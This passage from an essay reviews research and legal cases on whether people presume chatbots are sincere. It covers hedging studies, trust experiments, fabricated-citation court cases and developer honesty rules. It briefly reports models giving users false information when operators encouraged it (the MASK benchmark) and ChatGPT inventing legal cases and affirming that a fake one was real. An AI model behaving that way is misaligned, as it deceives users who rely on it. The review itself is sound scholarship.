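The models used genuine hedges more often than the non-experts did, so they did not sound certain about everything. They differed mainly in using about twice as much empty hedging. A reader who takes empty hedges as a sign that the writer has weighed the evidence may trust the text more because of them.

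Bakhshi combines these features into a score for how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its grounding. He multiplies the rate of rhetorical devices by the rate of performed hesitancy, then divides by 1 plus the rate of genuine markers. The average score was 0.017 for the models, 0.009 for experts and 0.012 for other people. Even at the experts' rate of 0.283, genuine markers lower the score by only about 22 per cent compared with a text that has none, so the models' higher score mostly reflects their rhetoric and performed hesitancy.

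Bakhshi measured wording and did not check whether the evidence supported the claims, so a plainly written falsehood could score well. A language model marked the texts, and he did not formally test its judgements against those of human readers. The models' instructions may also have affected the comparison, since they asked for a clear position, a counterargument and honest engagement with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it, because a writer told to discuss uncertainty may add general statements of uncertainty. He found no significant differences among the four models, but with only 12 to 31 texts from each he could easily have missed some.

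The findings are still a reason not to infer a model's confidence from its tone. Asad and colleagues' results are another, since an instruction about delivery could make a model more willing to defend an answer while hardly changing the belief it reported.

### Models as judges of a speaker

The Moore's paradox experiment by Zheng and colleagues tests whether models understand what an assertion requires of another speaker, not whether the models are sincere themselves. A model could understand that people are supposed to believe what they assert and still assert something it doesn't believe, as any competent liar does.

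For each of 200 everyday facts, Zheng and colleagues wrote a paradoxical sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They asked twelve models to imagine that Robin had sincerely made the statement and to say whether it made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, the paradoxical one less often and the contradiction least, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the paradoxical sentence generally didn't make it more acceptable, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

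The researchers then had Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add the second half as her own comment. As a check, they also tried "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," a paradoxical sentence about something that wasn't on the worksheet. The classroom setting should not make this sentence acceptable, because Robin asserts both halves herself. The table shows how many percentage points the setting added to the models' average acceptance of each sentence.

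| | With step-by-step reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Paradoxical sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Paradoxical sentence not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models therefore treated reading a sentence aloud differently from asserting it, especially when they reasoned first. They did not just become lenient about classroom remarks in general.

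The models' predictions about Robin also fitted the idea that assertion expresses belief. Suppose she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that she might say it wasn't safe, following her belief rather than her evidence. Most also ruled out her saying, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is."

Yet when asked what situation Robin might be in if she had said this, many of the same models accepted the situation they had just ruled out. They were therefore not working out her meaning from what they expected her to say. Three models avoided such conflicts when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but only one did so with it. Reasoning made the conflicts more common in every model family.

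The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on a remembered rule, though it may not show how they actually reached their verdicts. Another language model sorted 1,741 samples by the steps they contained. When the paradoxical sentence came with no context, the models cited a rule in 70 per cent of the samples, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. When the context made the sentence reasonable, they usually found another way to read it, for example by treating the first half as a report of what was on the page. Zheng and colleagues found no sample in which a model used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly assert.

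## Experiments on how people read chatbot statements

A traveller who reads a chatbot's answer "The last train leaves at 23:40" can't see the model's activations and rarely asks the same question twice to compare the answers. He may rely on the answer because he thinks the chatbot means what it says, because the answer sounds knowledgeable, or because earlier answers were right. Experiments can measure whether readers think a chatbot believes what it says (perceived sincerity), whether they think it is likely to be right (perceived competence), or only whether they act on its answer (reliance). Most have measured perceived competence or reliance.

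### How people treat one another

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed truth-default theory, which holds that people normally accept what others tell them without considering that it might be false. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as holding that people leave this state only if something in the situation seems "fishy". On this theory, the traveller believes the clerk without first judging him to be honest, and considers that he might be lying only after noticing something suspicious, such as the clerk already having his coat on.

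Levine thinks this default serves people well because most people are honest most of the time. In 2010 Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster published a survey that asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent reported none, and 5 per cent of the sample accounted for almost half of all the lies. Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan later followed 632 people for 91 days, and about three-quarters of them consistently reported few lies. Some people may have lied about how often they lie, but if the figures are roughly right, they support Grice's observation that people habitually tell the truth. They also suggest why people can get by without being good at spotting lies. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with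 the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

These lying rates give a reader little reason to extend the default to chatbots. Most clerks are honest, so a traveller who asks one a question will probably get an honest one. But a chatbot's users all rely on the same model, so if it gives a convenient falsehood in some situation, everyone who uses it in that situation is exposed to the same tendency.

Dan Sperber and colleagues offered a different account in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), arguing that people have mental capacities for guarding against accidental and deliberate misinformation. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, that listeners on this account start with tentative trust, then judge a claim mainly by how reliable its source seems and how plausible its content is. For Sperber and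 colleagues, a reliable source must be benevolent as well as competent, so a vigilant traveller would consider both whether the clerk knows the timetable and whether he wants to help.

Truth-default theory predicts that readers will believe a chatbot's answer unless something makes them suspicious. On this theory, they believe it without considering whether the chatbot is sincere. The theory doesn't settle whether knowing that a machine wrote the answer is enough to make them suspicious. Epistemic vigilance theory predicts that belief will vary with what readers think of the system and the answer. Ulmer and colleagues argue that this vigilance works less well with machines, because users can't assess the system's reasoning or intentions and often ask about subjects they don't know well enough to judge the answer.

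Both theories therefore predict that a traveller will believe a plausible train time from a chatbot. Their predictions differ more clearly when he has reason to doubt it, such as a low opinion of the system or an answer that contradicts itself.

People may carry their habits over to chatbots because conversation suggests that there is someone to converse with. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in beeps. Across many such studies, the ability to converse was one of the most reliable signs by which infants recognised an agent. A chatbot converses much better than the box did, so people may take it for an agent too, but they could do that without presuming that it is honest.

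### Whether people think a machine can lie

If people thought that machines couldn't lie, it would be odd to say that they presumed a machine's sincerity. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether 333 Americans thought a robot could lie. Each read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." In one version, she is in her office. In the other, she has gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happens to be true.

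When the statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that the human Ken had lied, and 92 per cent said so of the robot Ken. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said that the human had lied and 64 per cent said so of the robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most participants thought that both the human and the robot could lie by saying something true, as Marsili's definition of lying implies. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human. But when the statement turned out to be true, they were less willing to say that the robot had intended to deceive the guest than that the human had.

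Kneer's experiment comes closer than most to measuring perceived sincerity, but it doesn't test whether people presume it. The story states what Ken thinks, so participants didn't have to decide whether a robot has beliefs or whether its words match them. They only had to judge whether the word "lie" applied to a speaker whose belief they already knew. People can also agree that a robot in a story lied without expecting real robots to lie to them.

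*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) compared how 59 people interpreted replies that didn't fit the conversation. About half believed the replies came from a person, and half believed they came from an AI system. Participants could attribute a strange reply to irony, politeness or a misunderstanding. They chose misunderstanding 455 times for the AI and 177 times for the person. In the statistical model, the odds of this choice were about 18 times as high for the AI, though with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 69.

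This measures the intentions people attribute to a speaker, and the result has two possible readings. Unlike an ironic speaker, one who has misunderstood may believe the literal meaning of his words, so participants may have presumed that the AI was sincere but doubted its competence. Or they may have used "misunderstanding" to mean a fault, like one in a ticket machine, without thinking about what the system believed. Participants weren't asked which they meant.

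People also seem to blame real chatbots less readily than they blamed Kneer's robot. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 British and American users who had received what the survey called deceptive answers from ChatGPT. Half held its designers or creators responsible, 21 per cent held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10 per cent thought users should be accountable. Participants could assign responsibility to the company, whereas Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved, so the results don't strictly conflict. The survey also used "deceptive" broadly. The most common complaints were about oversimplified answers (54 per cent) and outdated ones (42 per cent), and someone can give such answers without being insincere.

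Among Zhan and colleagues' participants, 54 per cent said they had kept using ChatGPT as before, 39 per cent said they had cut down and 7 per cent said they had stopped. These figures are self-reported, and all participants had used ChatGPT within the past six months, so the survey would have excluded anyone who had given it up before then.

Later researchers have studied which lies people would accept from machines. In a study of deceptive robots reported by Queensland University of Technology, people found some lies acceptable, such as those told to protect someone from harm. Here too, participants judged a lie that the researchers had described to them. There appears to be no published experiment in which people read an ordinary chatbot answer, without being told what the system "thinks", and judge whether the system believed what it wrote.

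### Attributing a mind and taking advice

Someone who presumes a chatbot is sincere has to attribute at least a belief to it. If that presumption raises trust, people who attribute more of a mind to a chatbot might take more of its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested a version of this idea with 410 Americans.

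Participants answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and about 62 per cent of it was right, similar to the participants' own accuracy. When the advice disagreed with them, participants switched 58 per cent of the time, which did not improve their scores.

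Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental capacities. The 20 ratings fell into two groups, which Colombatto and colleagues call intelligence and experience. Intelligence, which included knowing, memory and deciding, averaged 59. Experience, which included happiness, guilt and resentment, averaged 12.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice. Among those who attributed little experience to it, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher accepted about three percentage points more of the conflicting advice. People who attributed more experience to it accepted less. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.10 with taking its advice, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

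Colombatto and colleagues found that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but didn't follow its advice more often. If the researchers had only asked people how much they trusted ChatGPT, they might have concluded the opposite.

The experiment measured reliance and something close to perceived competence, and none of its questions concerned honesty. But guilt was among the capacities that made up experience, and Kauffeld argues that the prospect of regret or blame entitles us to presume that a speaker is truthful. If people relied on chatbots for this reason, those who thought ChatGPT more capable of guilt should have taken more of its advice. Instead, people who attributed more experience to ChatGPT tended to take less. That result is for experience as a whole, not guilt alone, and it comes from a quiz where nobody had much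 reason to suspect a lie.

The quiz also gives some evidence about vigilance. Participants who received more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it, and acceptance did not fall between the first 20 questions and the last 20. Participants seem to have accepted advice by default and kept doing so despite errors. But they may have missed the errors, because they were poor judges of the answers and the procedure as described didn't tell them which country was larger. Outside the quiz, people sometimes do find out that a chatbot was wrong, for example when they miss a train because of its advice.

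Because Colombatto and colleagues didn't vary people's opinions of ChatGPT, they couldn't show that these opinions caused people to take its advice. Two other studies tried to change such opinions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) presented language models to 470 people as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion version affected the mental capacities people attributed to the models. But Stone's conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), found no such effect among 529 people when it compared news stories that described the systems in human terms with stories that used computational metaphors. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below infants and animals, but not robots, for experience. Both studies measured the mental capacities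 people attribute to language models, so even consistent results wouldn't have shown whether people take chatbots to be sincere.

Researchers also can't assume that people mean such ratings literally. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that someone might express by calling a chatbot conscious, only some of which are beliefs. A person might be giving the answer that seems expected in a survey, showing loyalty to an online community, or joining in a pleasant fiction. Someone who says that a chatbot "believes" the last train leaves at 23:40 could likewise mean several things. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have neither.

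People may have a practical reason to talk as if chatbots have beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can often predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with matching beliefs and goals. A user may therefore expect a chatbot to behave honestly, and plan around that, but still deny when asked that it believes anything.

### Length and expressions of doubt

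Readers could presume sincerity in a weaker sense by taking a chatbot's tone as a guide to how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Each of the 301 American participants judged 40 answers, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but the wording of an explanation can affect readers whichever model produced it.

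In the first set of experiments, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

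| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple-choice questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia questions | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was mostly missing from their explanations. The overestimates are harder to interpret because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. A reader used to easier questions might have expected higher accuracy without misjudging chatbots in general.

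In the second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones.

Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at picking out the right ones. Their score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The presumption of sincerity doesn't readily explain the added confidence. A clerk who recites the history of the 23:40 train isn't more likely to believe that it leaves at 23:40, though he may seem to know more about trains. The effect of length is good evidence that something other than presumed sincerity raises trust.

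Expressions of doubt also had a strong effect. Readers were least confident in answers that expressed doubt and most confident in answers that expressed certainty, although the researchers had chosen these phrases without regard to the model's own confidence. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question about two colliding carts and, because of its instructions, added that it was "not completely sure". Readers took such remarks at face value, which is consistent with presuming that the chatbot was sincerely reporting its doubts. But this doesn't show that they presumed sincerity, because they would probably also lose confidence in a timetable stamped "provisional" without thinking that the timetable had doubts.

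Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. Readers' estimates were more accurate for these answers, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that a chatbot is probably wrong doesn't tell you which answer is right. The study measured how competent readers thought the model was on each question, but not whether they thought it meant what it said.

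In the 2024 paper "I'm Not Sure, But...", Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared doubt phrased as the system's own with doubt phrased impersonally. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

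A significant result for one phrase and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that people respond more to doubt expressed in the first person. "It's not clear" could also suggest that the medical evidence is disputed, which isn't the system's fault. Kim and colleagues measured reliance and self-reported trust, and either could fall because the system seemed less competent.

In a 2025 follow-up with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system supplied sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This fits epistemic vigilance better than an undisturbed truth default, since readers noticed problems in the content. Again, they may have been checking only for mistakes, not for insincerity.

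An experiment that changed only the pronoun would be a cleaner test of whether readers respond to an apparent speaker. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,165 Americans' trust in information from a simulated language model that answered either in text or in text and speech. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared "I" with "The system", as well as text with speech, in 1,530 adults aged 18 to 78, and found differences between generations. Trust in information combines readers' judgments of a speaker's sincerity and competence, so even a strong effect of "I" would not show which judgment had changed.

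Ulmer and colleagues think that models should imitate some of the ways people express uncertainty, because users already know how to interpret them. But human hedges are imprecise. People use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17 to 89 per cent, and they hedge more when speaking to a boss or teacher, out of politeness as well as doubt. Hedging also limits what a speaker is held responsible for. A clerk who says he is sure about the 23:40 will look worse if it doesn't come than one who says he thinks so. In experiments with human speakers, confident ones were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in those who hedged lasted better.

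A chatbot that imitated human hedging well could make its answers easier to interpret, but it could also lead readers to assume that it had something to lose by being wrong. Ulmer and colleagues recognise that users may attribute human motives to these systems, although the systems' hedges reflect biases in their training. I think it therefore matters more that a chatbot's wording matches its accuracy than that it sounds human. If answers marked "about 70 per cent likely" are right about 70 per cent of the time, a reader can use them whether or not he thinks the chatbot is sincere.

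### An experiment that would isolate sincerity

None of these experiments shows whether readers trust a chatbot more when they presume it is sincere, with competence, wording and past accuracy held constant. Persuasion experiments don't show this either. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. The experiments measured changes in belief, and an argument can change someone's mind whether or not they think its author believes it.

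A better test would use two chatbots that are equally accurate but differ in sincerity. Researchers could tell participants about two systems that answer questions about train times, each of which is right 870 times in 1,000 (the numbers in this example are invented). Chatbot A always gives the time that its internal state marks as true. Chatbot B's internal state is more accurate than A's, but in 200 of the 1,000 cases B gives a different time from the one marked as true.

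| | Answers that match the internal state | Of these, true | Answers that don't match | Of these, true | True in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1,000 | 870 | 0 | 0 | 870 |
| Chatbot B | 800 | 776 | 200 | 94 | 870 |

Both systems would give answers of the same length and tone, and participants would learn that neither system's errors favour any railway company. Someone who cared only about catching a train should then rely on both equally. If participants bet more money on system A's answers, perceived sincerity itself would be raising their trust.

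A third group would learn only that their chatbot is right 870 times in 1,000. If these participants presume sincerity, they should treat it like A. Researchers can infer what the third group presumed from its reliance only if the first two groups differ in theirs. They would therefore also have to ask participants whether the chatbot gave the time that it had marked as true. They should ask this last because, on Levine's theory, a question about honesty might make people suspicious.

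Participants would also see a wrong answer and explain in their own words what had gone wrong. Other people, who didn't know which chatbot each explanation was about, would sort the explanations into lies, honest mistakes and malfunctions. Running the same experiment with station clerks in place of the chatbots would show how people describe the same pattern of errors when a person makes them. If participants called the clerk a liar and chatbot B broken, they would be reading the chatbot much as the traveller reads a timetable with misprints, even if they followed its advice as often as the clerk's.

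## What happens in deployed use, and who answers for false statements

Participants in a quiz experiment lose little by believing a wrong answer. In deployed use, lawyers have filed briefs that relied on nonexistent cases, and an airline passenger bought full-price tickets because a chatbot told him he could claim a discount afterwards. Courts and tribunals have described many such incidents in their decisions, and have sometimes had to decide who should pay.

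### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known incident is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, which summarises the June 2023 ruling, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find support for their brief because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with invented quotations and citations.

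When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the two lawyers who had cited them stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two had acted in bad faith, and penalized them more for refusing to correct their mistake than for making it. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

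The ruling also records why one of the lawyers believed ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, testified that he assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere. If he couldn't locate one himself, he supposed that it was unpublished or under appeal. He didn't realize that ChatGPT could make up a case. So far, he seems to have been using it like a search engine, as a mere source of information. But he also asked ChatGPT whether the Varghese case was real, and believed it when it said yes. People don't usually ask a search engine whether it is telling the truth. Schwartz seems to have treated ChatGPT as both a source and an informant, perhaps without noticing the difference.

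Three years later, a lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake despite having more warning. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he had Claude write a brief, and that a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. According to the judge's order of 18 May 2026, the lawyer had believed the output was accurate. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

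Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His database includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few unconfirmed allegations he judged worth including. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). When it held 1,600, about 70 per cent came from the United States, where court records are easier to search. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026).

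The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem a major one. Some of the fall may come from delay, because he keeps finding older decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, courts had made about 1,400 of these decisions by the end of March and made another 435 by the end of June. The database held only 1,455 in mid-May, so it was probably missing some decisions already made. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise.

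The total of 2,334 cases is almost certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. But the database also makes chatbots look unfairly bad, because it contains only failures. Nobody counts the briefs in which a chatbot's citations were correct, or in which a lawyer removed the false ones before filing, so the total can't be turned into an error rate.

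UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, whose tests found that legal research tools invented or misstated material in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers, even though these tools look up documents before answering. That rate applies to the tools and questions the researchers chose, and the tools have changed since.

These records are also weak evidence of why people believed the text. The Louisiana lawyer thought the output was accurate, perhaps because he trusted Claude to be honest, because he thought it knew the cases, or because he was in a hurry. Lawyers who face a penalty have an interest in seeming naive rather than dishonest, so even Schwartz's testimony may not fully describe what he thought.

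### News answers, and whether people check them

An audit avoids some of these problems by starting with questions instead of known failures. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported on about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Thirty-one per cent had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

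The 45 per cent figure could include answers that were true but credited the wrong broadcaster, so it is not a rate of false statements. The journalists also asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible, which most users don't do. Even so, one in five answers had a major inaccuracy, which is a lot for a news service. Some assistants still named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died. Relying on old information in this way suggests a lack of competence rather than insincerity. The assistants have all had newer models since, so the exact figures are out of date.

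BBC research published alongside the audit found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarize the news accurately. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in six countries in 2025 and found that about half of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them. Only about a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources.

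People may be less careful at work. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66 per cent of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Fifty-six per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures don't show how often either happened or how important the tasks were.

"Trust" could mean many things to the people who answered these surveys. The quiz experiment on advice showed that people can say they trust ChatGPT more without following its advice more often. The surveys included no question about whether a chatbot believes its answers, so the results are evidence that people rely on chatbots, but not that people presume chatbots are sincere.

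### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

When courts fine someone for a brief full of invented cases, they fine the lawyer, who vouched for the brief by signing it. But no one signs the answers a chatbot gives directly to customers. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, had to decide who was responsible for such an answer.

Rivers (2024) recounts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after the journey.

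Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee told him that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate. Nothing suggests that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought one ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, both at full price, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February he sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada did not pay the refund, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

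Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

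He then applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It had made the statement negligently.
4. He had reasonably relied on it.
5. His reliance had caused him a loss.

Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt could have followed the link, but the airline had not explained why the linked page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

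Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot believed what it wrote, because negligence depends on whether the airline took proper care, and an airline can be careless about a statement that no person or machine believes. He in effect treated the chatbot like a posted timetable and held the airline responsible for the error. He also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot without checking. A reader can therefore have a legal right to rely on a chatbot's statement without having a right to presume that it is sincere.

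The airline also fits two philosophical accounts better than its chatbot does. It can be sanctioned, as Butlin and Viebahn require of anything that asserts, and it has money and a reputation to lose, which the resentment-based inference depends on. On the assurance view, though, Moffatt would want someone who had accepted responsibility for his belief, and the airline tried to refuse that responsibility.

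The decision carries limited legal weight. Sookman (2024), in *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot*, calls it a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought this low-level decision analysed the problem rather superficially. The airline also said its contract terms protected it, but didn't give the tribunal a copy. Another company with a clear disclaimer and a better-prepared defence might win.

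### Other courts and new laws

In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation suit brought in Georgia by Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. The answer described Walters as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation, which was false. Riehl soon discovered the mistake and didn't publish the accusation.

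The court ruled against Walters. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had included a warning that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, so the court held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as a statement of actual fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

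Moffatt therefore seems to have had more right than Riehl to rely on what he read. Moffatt asked a company about its own fares on its own website, and nobody appears to have warned him, whereas Riehl asked a general-purpose chatbot about a third party after several warnings. The legal questions also differed, because defamation concerns harm to the person described and Riehl was only the reader. Still, the warnings worked much like opting out in Grice's sense, and the court took them seriously.

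A Hamburg court was stricter with xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in September 2025. Grok had falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In a preliminary order, the court told xAI to stop spreading the claim, which Grok had posted from a public account that xAI ran.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's submission. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, so the law doesn't make a company liable for every false answer.

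The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the price of a taxi after a missed train. A false statement from a chatbot will often cause only financial loss.

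### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have written honesty rules that come much closer to requiring sincerity than the law does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Under it, Claude should assert only what it believes to be true, express no more or less confidence than it has, and avoid creating false impressions, even through literally true statements. Claude should not tell white lies either, though many people consider them harmless or even kind.

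The constitution applies these norms only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. Performative assertions are ones that both sides understand are not direct expressions of the speaker's views, so Claude can write a persuasive essay, suggest arguments it rejects or play a villain without being dishonest.

The distinction helps only if the user knows which kind of statement he is reading. That is usually obvious, but a long conversation can move from fiction to advice without either side marking the change. A passenger who has spent an hour writing a story about trains with a chatbot may not know whether the departure time in its last message is real or part of the story.

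OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, also tells them not to mislead users. In the 2025 versions, this covers deliberate falsehoods and omissions that would materially change what the user understands. Models should also express uncertainty when they have it. A user can override the rule against lying, for example by asking for a game that involves bluffing, but a business that builds a product on the model can't. A railway that had its chatbot say 23:10 to empty the station early would be asking it to break both companies' rules.

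These documents state what developers aim for in training, but don't guarantee that a model will comply. The MASK benchmark found that models often gave users false information when an operator encouraged it, which such rules forbid. Still, outsiders can test models against the rules. If a model follows an operator's instruction to deceive its user, the developer can't claim that it intended this behavior.

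The terms of use are much more cautious. OpenAI tells users not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information, and Anthropic tells them not to rely on Claude's without confirming it independently. A company can consistently ask its model to be honest and warn customers that it may be wrong, because the rules for the model mostly concern sincerity and the warnings concern truth. Similarly, a railway could train its clerks never to lie and still print on every ticket that it accepts no liability for their mistakes. A traveller who read both the training rules and the ticket would learn that the railway wanted its clerks to be honest but would not compensate him if one misdirected him.

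### Training a model to confess

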